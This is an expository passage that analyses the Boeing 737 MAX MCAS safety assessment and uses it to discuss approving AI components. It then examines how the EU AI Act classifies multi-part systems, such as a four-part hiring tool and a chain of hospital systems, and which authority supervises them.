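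On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. This time the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The pilots seem to have switched off the motor, but the nose was still heavy, and they apparently switched the motor back on shortly before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

### How Boeing rated the danger

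Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning it could reduce control or add to the pilots' work but should not destroy the aircraft. By convention, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

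The rating depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would notice the movement and correct it within about four seconds. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, gives the speed at which MCAS moved the stabiliser as 0.27 degrees per second. The expected movement was therefore:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

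But the first activation lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. At the same speed, these activations would move the stabiliser 2.7 and 2.4 degrees, more than twice as far. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each one before the next.

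Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating what might have caused the movement. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had not tested whether pilots could identify the problem amid these alarms. The NTSB concluded that the safety assessment had not adequately considered how the alarms might affect the pilots.

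The panel doubted some of the arithmetic too. In less usual flight conditions, Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", which meant that it had to be rarer than one in ten million. Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so MCAS itself needed to achieve only one in ten thousand:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

In the panel's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating how reliable a system had to be.

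Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during development. The panel's chairman described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing's pilots tried the new version in a simulator and kept the same hazard rating. But the formal safety assessment covered only revision C of the software requirements, which had values for high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of revision D or E.

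Another Boeing analysis covered only the worst case, in which one angle sensor failed completely while the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that MCAS had greatly increased the danger of a single false reading, which is much more likely than the two failures together.

### Who held each piece of the assessment

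The FAA had sole responsibility for approving the MAX in the United States, but nobody there seems to have had the full picture. JATR and Insurance Journal (2020), which covered a report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, describe how the information was divided:

| Group | Its part in the assessment |
|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Designed MCAS and kept the detailed hazard analysis in internal documents |
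| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Took over approval of safety documents on MCAS |
| FAA certification engineers | Received a summary of the hazards late and did not learn of the major revisions |
| FAA flight-test staff | Knew that MCAS worked over a wider range of speeds |
| FAA staff who reviewed pilot training | Agreed to remove MCAS from the manuals without knowing about the revisions |

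Boeing failed to submit certification documents describing MCAS's greater power, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and more as the project continued. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. It did not object to delegation itself, which it noted most aviation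 authorities use.

HSToday reported that a later audit by the Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This suggests that the process itself was inadequate and that stricter compliance might not have prevented the crashes.

### Changes after the crashes

In 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners consider every alarm that could accompany a failure before assuming pilots will respond correctly. The international panel recommended that the FAA evaluate each change as part of the whole aircraft, including its crew. The panel found that the existing rule, which let a manufacturer reassess only the changed parts and the areas they affected, dealt poorly with changes that accumulated or interacted.

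The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The first safety issues listed in its review, FAA (2022), are the reliance on one sensor and the repeated MCAS commands. The revised software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command. It also bars the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. In August 2024 the FAA wrote into its regulations that no single failure may cause a catastrophe on a large airliner. The panel had complained in 2019 that companies could rely on "geriatric guidance" because updates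 to those rules were delayed.

### When can a later user trust an approval?

The aviation schemes and the MCAS failures suggest four conditions:

- **A bounded function.** The approval should state what the part can do and limit how much harm it can cause if it fails. MCAS had no effective limit on repeated movements of the stabiliser.
- **Stated assumptions about use.** The supplier should write down what it expects of other parts and of people, in terms that somebody can test. Boeing did state how it expected pilots to respond, but it had not tested that with a realistic failure.
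- **A new check at integration.** The integrator should test the part inside the finished system, including when its inputs are wrong. Moving the stabiliser in a simulator could not show what a false sensor reading would do.
- **Notice of changes.** The approval should cover an exact version, and any change should prompt a new analysis. The MCAS assessment stopped at revision C.

All four are necessary because each covers a different kind of failure. For instance, a customer might receive notice of every change to MCAS and still not discover that pilots respond too slowly. Even together, they don't guarantee safety, because an integrator can check for the wrong failures, but they give a regulator something specific to inspect.

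The medication assistant's language model, retriever and rule engine meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | LLM served over the internet | Retriever | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | Only if other software limits what it can do | Yes for the search program, less so for its documents | Yes |
| Stated assumptions | Incomplete, because its uses are so varied | Possible, including the types of document it expects | Possible for every input |
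| Check at integration | By sampling | With test questions on the current collection | Often with every possible input |
| Notice of changes | Depends on the developer | Needed for the program and the documents | Needed for the program and every rule |

The LLM is the hardest part to approve in advance, because its developer cannot list every condition for safe use. The integrator can limit the consequences of the model's mistakes, for example by allowing it only to draft orders that the rule engine and a doctor must check. A regulator could approve that arrangement but could not safely extend the approval to a product that lets the model send orders itself.

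Updates make this harder still. Some developers offer unchanging versions of a model but eventually withdraw them. If a version were available for a year and its acceptance took six months, the approval would be useful for at most the remaining six. A regulator could require longer support, though this might keep hospitals on an older and less accurate model.

A regulator could approve the retriever's search program separately from the process that updates its documents. Aviation has a separate standard, DO-200, for processing data such as navigation databases, which change far more often than the software that reads them. A hospital could similarly require a source and date for each new drug label, and a check that it has replaced the old one. The integrator would still need to test the retriever on each hospital's records.

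The **rule engine** comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but a hospital that changes a dose limit has changed the part, even if the program stays the same. EASA treats such settings in avionics like other elements of the software and assigns them the same safety level as the component that uses them.

MCAS also followed fixed rules, and it pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the angle was too steep. More testing of the rules with correct sensor readings would not have exposed the problem. The rule engine has the same weakness if it relies on an outdated blood test. Like Boeing's four-second figure, "the doctor will notice" is an assumption about how a person will respond. The integrator should test it with busy doctors and realistic false alarms.

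### Aviation standards for machine learning

Aviation's existing software standards do not suit machine learning well. Under them, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. A neural network that recognises runways learned to do so from examples, so no particular line of its code implements that requirement.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill this gap. It was still a draft in late 2025. The first edition concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. An exact version of such a model is easier to approve because the model does not change in flight.

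EASA published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not more independent systems. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the AI will operate and show that their training data represent those conditions, which extends the idea of a usage domain to data. A runway detector with fixed software and a known camera could fit this approach. A general-purpose LLM that its developer can replace remotely would fit much less easily, even if its answers were accurate enough for use in flight.

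## How the EU AI Act classifies a system made of several parts

Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a company's duties depend mostly on what its finished system is for. A part that carries no special duties on its own can therefore become part of a heavily regulated system when someone connects it to other software. In aviation, by contrast, suppliers can earn credit for a part before anyone installs it in an aircraft.

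### Models and systems

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini models, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The chapter on these models has applied since August 2025.

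The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system is the working product, whereas an LLM alone is a model. If the LLM's developer adds a chat window, the result is a general-purpose AI system. If another company then builds a recruiting tool on top, that tool is a system with a specific purpose.

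In the notation *f(L, C, D)*, the Act's rules for models apply to *L*, the language models, and its rules for systems apply to the whole of *f*. An LLM developer can therefore meet all its duties while a start-up's product that uses the LLM breaks the law.

### Two routes to the high-risk category

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documents, make human oversight possible, show that their systems are accurate and robust, and complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

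**Regulated products.** This category covers a system that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The law firm Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* gives some of the Commission's examples. Software that monitors a train's speed to prevent collisions has a safety function. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently does not, but it can still count as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Most smart fridges and televisions fall outside the definition.

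Annex III of the Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Hiring is on the list because it controls entry to the labour market. An AI tool used by a personnel department is not high-risk under Annex III unless its purpose matches one of the listed uses.

The Act does not list prescribing as a high-risk use. The medication assistant would still be high-risk through the product route if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which seems likely for software that proposes doses.

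The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 in a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

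### The draft rule on combined systems

The Commission published its draft guidelines in three documents on 19 May 2026. The deadline had been 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission first invited comments until 23 June, then extended the period to 23 July (AI Act Service Desk, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected final adoption by the end of the year, while Slaughter and May found no formal timetable. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

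Under the document on listed uses, the European Commission treats a configuration of several AI systems as a single AI system if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs may materially influence a decision about an individual. The stated aim is to prevent companies from avoiding the rules through design, so "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

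This rule matters most for Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of a listed use. A provider can claim the exemption if the system is intended to do one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a drafted text;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
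4. prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work. Requiring a person to approve each output does not by itself take a system out of the category.

Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption from high-risk classification. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can later overrule them, and it can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Commission wants the exemption's four conditions to be read narrowly, but the law firm Slaughter and May says it is still unclear how they will work in practice.

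Under the draft, a module that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. In the Commission's example, an AI tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the provider adds a function that compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates, the tool becomes high-risk.

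Under the draft, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable from the system and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual's case. A function that is put into service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose is outside the high-risk category.

### A hiring system in four parts

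Suppose a software company sells supermarkets a hiring system made from four parts, each from a different supplier:

- a **parser**, an AI model that reads CVs and enters jobs, dates and qualifications in a database;
- a **filter**, an ordinary program that rejects anyone with less than two years' experience in shops;
- an **LLM** that writes a short summary of each remaining application;
- a **ranking model**, trained on past hiring decisions, that scores the candidates and puts them in order.

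A recruiter reads the summaries and usually interviews the 20 candidates at the top.

Sold separately, the parser would probably be exempt. The European Commission lists an almost identical tool, which organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. (The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, a slip that the final version may correct.)

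The CV summariser is the hardest of the four parts to classify. The LLM is a model, but instructions to summarise CVs make it a system, and its classification depends on what it writes. The Commission distinguishes general information that supports a person's assessment from a specific evaluation of the case. A summary that lists a candidate's jobs in order might be preparatory, while a comment such as "limited experience of managing people" is closer to an evaluation. Even a neutral summary has to leave something out, whereas the Commission's example of harmless software displays an *unaltered* employment history.

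The ranking model is clearly high-risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that scores candidates and sorts them into groups such as "high fit". Recruiters can override its scores, but it is still high-risk because they base their decisions mainly on those scores. The model also profiles the candidates, so it would not qualify for the exemption even if its task were narrow.

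| Part | Sold separately | In the assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Probably exempt | Loses the exemption, because it feeds the ranking |
| Filter | Probably not an AI system | A component of the high-risk system |
| LLM summariser | Depends on whether it evaluates candidates | Part of the high-risk system |
| Ranking model | High-risk | Makes the whole system high-risk |

If the company added a tool for booking interviews, that tool could stay exempt. The Commission's version matches calendars, sends reminders and records requests for help such as sign-language interpretation, but does not affect who gets the job. This would change if the integrator let the ranking model read those requests, because the booking tool would then pass information about disabilities to the part that scores people, and it would be hard to call the two separable.

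### Why the filter matters

On its own, the filter may fall outside the Act, even though it rejects more people than any other part. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its output, but the filter applies a two-year rule that a person wrote. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The European Commission also notes that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system.

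The classification is less clear if a company uses machine learning to find the cut-off that best predicted who stayed in the job, and an employee then types "two years" into the filter. The filter still only compares two numbers, so it is probably not an AI system. The model that found the cut-off probably is, and it could itself be high-risk if the company intended it for selecting staff.

Connecting the filter to the parser may be enough to make the pair high-risk, even without the LLM and the ranking model, because together they analyse and filter job applications, which is a listed use. The draft does not quite settle this, because its main sentence refers to "several AI systems" and this pair contains only one. But the filter would reject people based on dates supplied by the parser, so the parser would fail the Commission's test for a separable part. Exempting the pair would also make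 little sense, since the two steps together decide who is rejected.

An invented example shows what could go wrong. A supermarket receives 1,000 applications, and 600 of the applicants have enough experience. One CV in ten uses a layout that the parser cannot read properly, so it records no experience for those people. If the layout is equally common among qualified and unqualified applicants, the filter wrongly rejects:

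600 × 0.10 = 60 people

The filter has applied its rule correctly every time. The ranking model receives the other 540 qualified applicants and might order them perfectly, so a test of that model alone would find nothing wrong. If the unusual layout is common in another country, most of the 60 could be immigrants. The integrator would have to compare the original CVs with the final shortlist to discover this.

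If the whole system is classified as high-risk, the integrator is responsible for that comparison, because its accuracy and risk management duties apply from the CV to the shortlist. Without the whole-system rule, the integrator could argue that its duties began when the candidates reached the ranking model.

If applicants typed their years of experience into a form, the same filter could reject 400 of them without any high-risk duties applying. That is still slightly odd, because applicants who fail the two-year rule lose the same opportunity either way. One defence is that anyone can read the rule and challenge it, while a parser's mistakes are hard to see. EU laws on discrimination and data protection can also apply to both versions.

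### When an integrator or user becomes the provider

The provider carries most of the duties for a high-risk system. Usually this is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, which here means the integrator. Article 25 can move those duties to someone else. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, user or other company becomes the provider:

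- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A supermarket chain might rebrand the hiring system, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently.
- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system**, and the system remains high-risk.
- **It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.** A company might turn a general chat assistant into a tool that ranks applicants.

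The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limits and ways the system can fail, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one.

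A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model. If the parser were open-source, its developers would not need this agreement with the integrator, but the developer of an open-source LLM would. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Trade secrets remain protected under all these duties.

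These provisions resemble the FAA's scheme for reusable software, but under the Act no regulator issues a letter accepting the part. One company gives the evidence to another, and the next integrator cannot rely on the parser's exemption as an approval.

It can be hard to tell whether a user has changed a system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they start using the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare applicants' skills. Nobody decided to deploy a hiring system. If this counts as a change of purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and thousands of other companies might too. If it does not, candidates could face the same automated comparisons without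 the protections for high-risk systems. An AI agent that starts screening applicants as one step in a larger task creates a similar problem, since no person chose that purpose.

The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 in May 2026. It does not appear to have published a draft by early December.

### When an update makes a new system

A substantial modification makes a high-risk system legally new, so it needs another conformity assessment. A change is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, a company need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

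CERRE's paper, by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

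Smaller changes are harder to judge:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only the entry-level jobs that the vendor assessed.
- It retrains the model on the latest year of applications, which slightly changes the results for different groups of people.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying LLM with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

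The answer in each case depends partly on what the first assessment covered. A provider that assesses a wide range of settings and updates in advance will need fewer new assessments later, which is reasonable if it tests the whole range. But a provider could also describe the range broadly and test only the middle of it, leaving a gap like the one in Boeing's assessment of MCAS.

CERRE's most difficult example is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on System C's output. Each system passed its own conformity assessment.

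Vendor A then recalibrates its model, making it more accurate for elderly patients. It had declared this kind of update in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose, with invented numbers, that System C uses its more sensitive setting for patients with an estimated risk of at least 10%. The old version of System A gave an elderly patient 12%, and the new one gives her 8%. System C now waits for worse readings before it alerts a nurse for her. The new estimate may be better, but vendor C tested its alarm with the old estimates, and nobody has checked whether the setting is still safe.

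This is an interaction risk, and the definition of substantial modification does not handle it well because it covers changes to a single assessed system. CERRE concludes that it is unclear where the modification took place or which company should answer for it. The whole-system rule would suggest treating the chain as one system, but the Commission wrote it for listed uses, and medical devices normally qualify as high-risk through the product route. Even if the rule applied, the chain would need a provider. The hospital is the obvious candidate because it connected the four systems, but it probably knows less about each system than its vendor does.

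The Act also does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. CERRE recommends that the Commission clarify who should notify whom. It also suggests considering periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. These checks would address the kind of gradual change that troubled the experts who reviewed the 737 MAX, but they would cost companies more.

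CERRE otherwise argues for keeping routine updates outside the rules, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. The concern is fair, but the series that includes the paper received support or input from companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which would benefit from that reading. A narrower remedy would be enough for the hospital. Vendor A could send it the new version before release, and the hospital could run last month's patient data through all four systems to see which alarms change.

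### Should the whole-system rule stay?

The whole-system rule stops companies from avoiding the Act by splitting a system into separate products. A company could sell an AI service that measures how similar two documents are, and a separate program that sorts any list by a number. The similarity service looks harmless, and the sorting program is not AI. But a recruiter could use them together to rank candidates by how closely their CVs match a job advert. A regulator that examined each product separately might never find a high-risk system.

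The rule also makes one company responsible for how the parts connect, as the coder was responsible for safety in the experiments on teams of AI agents. That company, the integrator, can at least follow an application through all four parts of the hiring system.

The main objection is that the integrator is responsible for an LLM it cannot inspect. The integrator can still learn a good deal by testing the model from outside. For example, it could submit 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, which would expose a large bias. The test would not explain the bias or show what data the developer used for training, and the integrator would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

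Article 25 is meant to make developers supply the missing information, but they have reasons to avoid doing so. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A developer that clearly prohibits hiring uses can avoid that classification. It also has no duty to help a company that turns the system into a hiring tool anyway.

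The paragraph on suppliers contains no such exception, so the same developer might still have to help if its system became a component of a high-risk one. CERRE pointed out this conflict before the EU published the amended text, which did not remove it. The Commission could resolve it in its guidelines on Article 25. The sensible reading is that a developer which knowingly sells a model for use in a hiring system must help its buyer, even if its general terms prohibit that use.

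A small integrator may not be able to make a large developer sign a useful agreement, and it would have few other suppliers to choose from. It would be better to make the AI Office's model contract terms compulsory for suppliers of general-purpose models, at least for the information in Article 25 about known failures and access for testing, than to weaken the whole-system rule. If the rule were weakened, the parser, the filter and the LLM would affect applicants in the same way, but fewer companies would have to check the result. The integrator knows the use and mainly needs to learn how the model has failed before and when it is about to change, so developers would not need to prepare evidence for every possible use, which they would say they cannot do.

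## Which authority supervises such a system in the EU

Under Article 75 of the EU's AI Act, the authority that supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model depends mainly on who developed that model. Two companies that sell identical hiring tools in the EU can therefore answer to different authorities, even though they owe the same duties under the Act because their tools have the same purpose.

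National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They check products on sale in their own country and can order a company to fix or withdraw them. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Since 27 July 2026, it has also been the sole supervisor of some systems built on those models.

### What changed in 2026

The 2024 version of Article 75 gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but it did not settle whether national authorities could also act against that provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also postponed the high-risk rules, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent", so a national authority cannot run its own case against such a provider.

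| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One provider develops the model and the system | AI Office may monitor and supervise | AI Office alone supervises and enforces |
| Two companies in one group develop them | Not mentioned | AI Office alone |
| System is, or is built into, a very large platform or search engine | Not mentioned | AI Office alone |
| Exceptions | None | Four |

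"Very large" services are those that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For these services, it doesn't matter who developed the model or whether the system uses a general-purpose model.

The Commission already had exclusive charge of general-purpose models and supervised the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act so, mainly for coherence, the legislators wanted one body to examine a company's model and its own products together. For a platform, the AI Office starts from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

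According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the exclusive power covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group, so it does not cover most customers. For example, a supermarket that buys a hiring tool from a model developer still answers to its national authority for how it uses the tool.

### The four exceptions

National authorities keep the following systems even when one company developed both the model and the system:

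- systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity;
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges to research the law.

The Act lists justice tools in the same category as tools intended to influence elections, but the last exception returns supervision of only the justice tools to national authorities.

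The third exception depends on who provides the system. If a police force develops its own model and builds a system on it, a national authority supervises the force in both roles. If the force buys the system from a model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police. The exception is also awkwardly drafted, because it applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", a paragraph about financial institutions. Read literally, that condition could exclude the police and border authorities. The legislators probably meant the condition to apply only to banks and insurers. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a note from the negotiations, describes the exceptions as covering law enforcement and border management without this limit.

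The four exceptions do not apply to the very large platforms and search engines, so the AI Office supervises any system built into one of them, whatever the system does.

### Three versions of one system

Suppose a company develops an LLM and sells a hiring tool that uses it to summarise CVs and rank candidates. A Spanish start-up builds the same tool on the same LLM, with the same instructions, and each candidate gets the same score from both tools. A third company puts the LLM into software that proposes drug doses and counts as a medical device.

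| Version | Who supervises the system's provider | Who supervises an independent customer | Who supervises the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool from the LLM's developer | AI Office | National authority | AI Office |
| Same tool from the start-up | National authority | National authority | AI Office |
| LLM inside a medical device | National authority for devices | National authority | AI Office |

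The third row would stay the same if the LLM's developer also made the device, because the exception for regulated products overrides the ownership test. The first two rows differ only because of who owns the LLM and the tool. If both tools ranked people lower for taking parental leave, applicants would suffer the same harm, but the AI Office would judge one provider and a national authority the other, and they could reach different conclusions about the same scores.

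This example mostly describes future supervision, because the high-risk duties have not started yet for either kind of product. For now, a supervisor can mainly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

Supervision of the second tool might also move to the AI Office if the LLM's developer bought the start-up, even if the tool's code stayed the same. That depends on whether "developed by" refers to the start-up's owner when it wrote the software or its current owner, which Article 75 does not specify.

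Article 75 is also hard to apply to a system that uses several models, because it refers to "the model and the system" as if there were only one model. A developer might build a hiring tool that summarises CVs with the developer's own LLM and ranks them with a rival's. If only one of the models has to come from the tool's developer, the AI Office supervises the tool. If all of them must, a national authority supervises it, and the developer could move supervision to the AI Office by switching the ranking step to its own LLM.

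National authorities would probably supervise most AI agents, since few agent developers run their own models. But the leading AI laboratories' own products may have far more users, so the AI Office could supervise a larger share of the market than of the products.

### How the authorities have to work together

Since the AI Office and the national authorities each have only part of the relevant information, Article 75 sets out several ways for them to share it.

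Providers normally report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. But the provider of a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office reports to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the LLM's developer had its EU base in Ireland and its tool caused a serious incident in Portugal, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority. The provision does not mention informing the Portuguese one.

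A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office of breaking the AI Act can ask the AI Office to assess the case. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected breach, and give good reasons. The AI Office then has four months to reply that it intends to use its powers or to explain why it won't. Article 75 sets no deadline for finishing the case.

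If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access, provided it has first made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information. The AI Office must then, within 30 days, supply whatever it considers relevant. This procedure dates from 2024 and matters most for systems like the start-up's, whose provider cannot inspect the LLM.

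Suppose that in 2028 the Portuguese authority suspects both hiring tools of ranking people lower for taking parental leave. It can investigate the start-up's tool the same day and, if the LLM's developer refuses to cooperate, get information through the AI Office within 30 days of asking. For the developer's own tool, it can only send the AI Office a request and wait. If that tool screens 5,000 applicants a month in Portugal, 20,000 people could go through it before the AI Office has to reply. Meanwhile, the authority could check the employers that deploy the tool, but it could not order the developer to correct it.

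Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the national authority for each affected market. The national authority cannot veto the decision, unlike a medicines authority, which can veto a drug-coated stent during EU review.

**Conformity assessment.** Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. If such a system falls under the AI Office, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. If a notified body performs badly, the Commission can end its delegation at once. The rule will probably matter mostly for biometric systems such as face recognition, because providers of hiring tools and most other listed uses assess their own systems, and regulated products are outside the AI Office's remit.

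National authorities must in turn assist the AI Office with inspections, and the relevant authority must help whenever the AI Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system.

### What the governments argued about

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler procedures but asked for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, according to a Mondaq timeline. National governments made the most detailed criticisms, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects their written comments on a draft from February, when the text exempted only regulated products and critical infrastructure.

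Germany supported central supervision of the largest platforms and wanted the AI Office to oversee systems from the developers of the most powerful models, except regulated products. But it objected that the general rule would assign authorities arbitrarily, "based on the model's developer rather than the system's risk". It expected more systems to come under central supervision as companies in more industries developed models. It also wanted financial supervisors to keep their role.

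The Dutch government feared that if the AI Office declined a case, no national authority could take it, even one that suspected a breach. It also doubted that the AI Office would have enough expertise in every field, and it wanted to leave deployers out of the office's exclusive power.

Poland warned that companies could avoid oversight by putting the model and the system into separate but dependent firms. It wanted the test to depend on the firms' actual relationship. The wording about a shared "undertaking" partly addresses this, but Czechia and Italy complained that the term was unclear, and Italy suggested "group" might be better. The final law kept "undertaking" without defining it.

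Austria objected to the AI Office supervising high-risk systems at all, arguing that a high-risk system needs a specific purpose, while a general-purpose system by definition has many. It also insisted that independent national bodies supervise AI in policing, border control and the courts. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases. Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters, proposed that the AI Office act on a platform only if the home country had not.

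The governments got some of what they wanted. The Council's next draft added the exceptions for police, border, judicial and financial bodies. The final law leaves supervision of independent deployers to national authorities, as the Netherlands asked. The AI Office must give reasons for declining a case, but a national authority still cannot take the case over, so the gap the Netherlands identified remains. Austria's definitional argument failed, since the final text expressly gives the AI Office supervision of some high-risk systems.

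Parliament's main addition on this point was about resources. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament's draft required adequate staff, money and technical means for the AI Office. The final law provides for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The AI Office's powers were still unresolved late in the talks, although Agence Europe's *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement* cites a source as saying that the two sides were not far apart.

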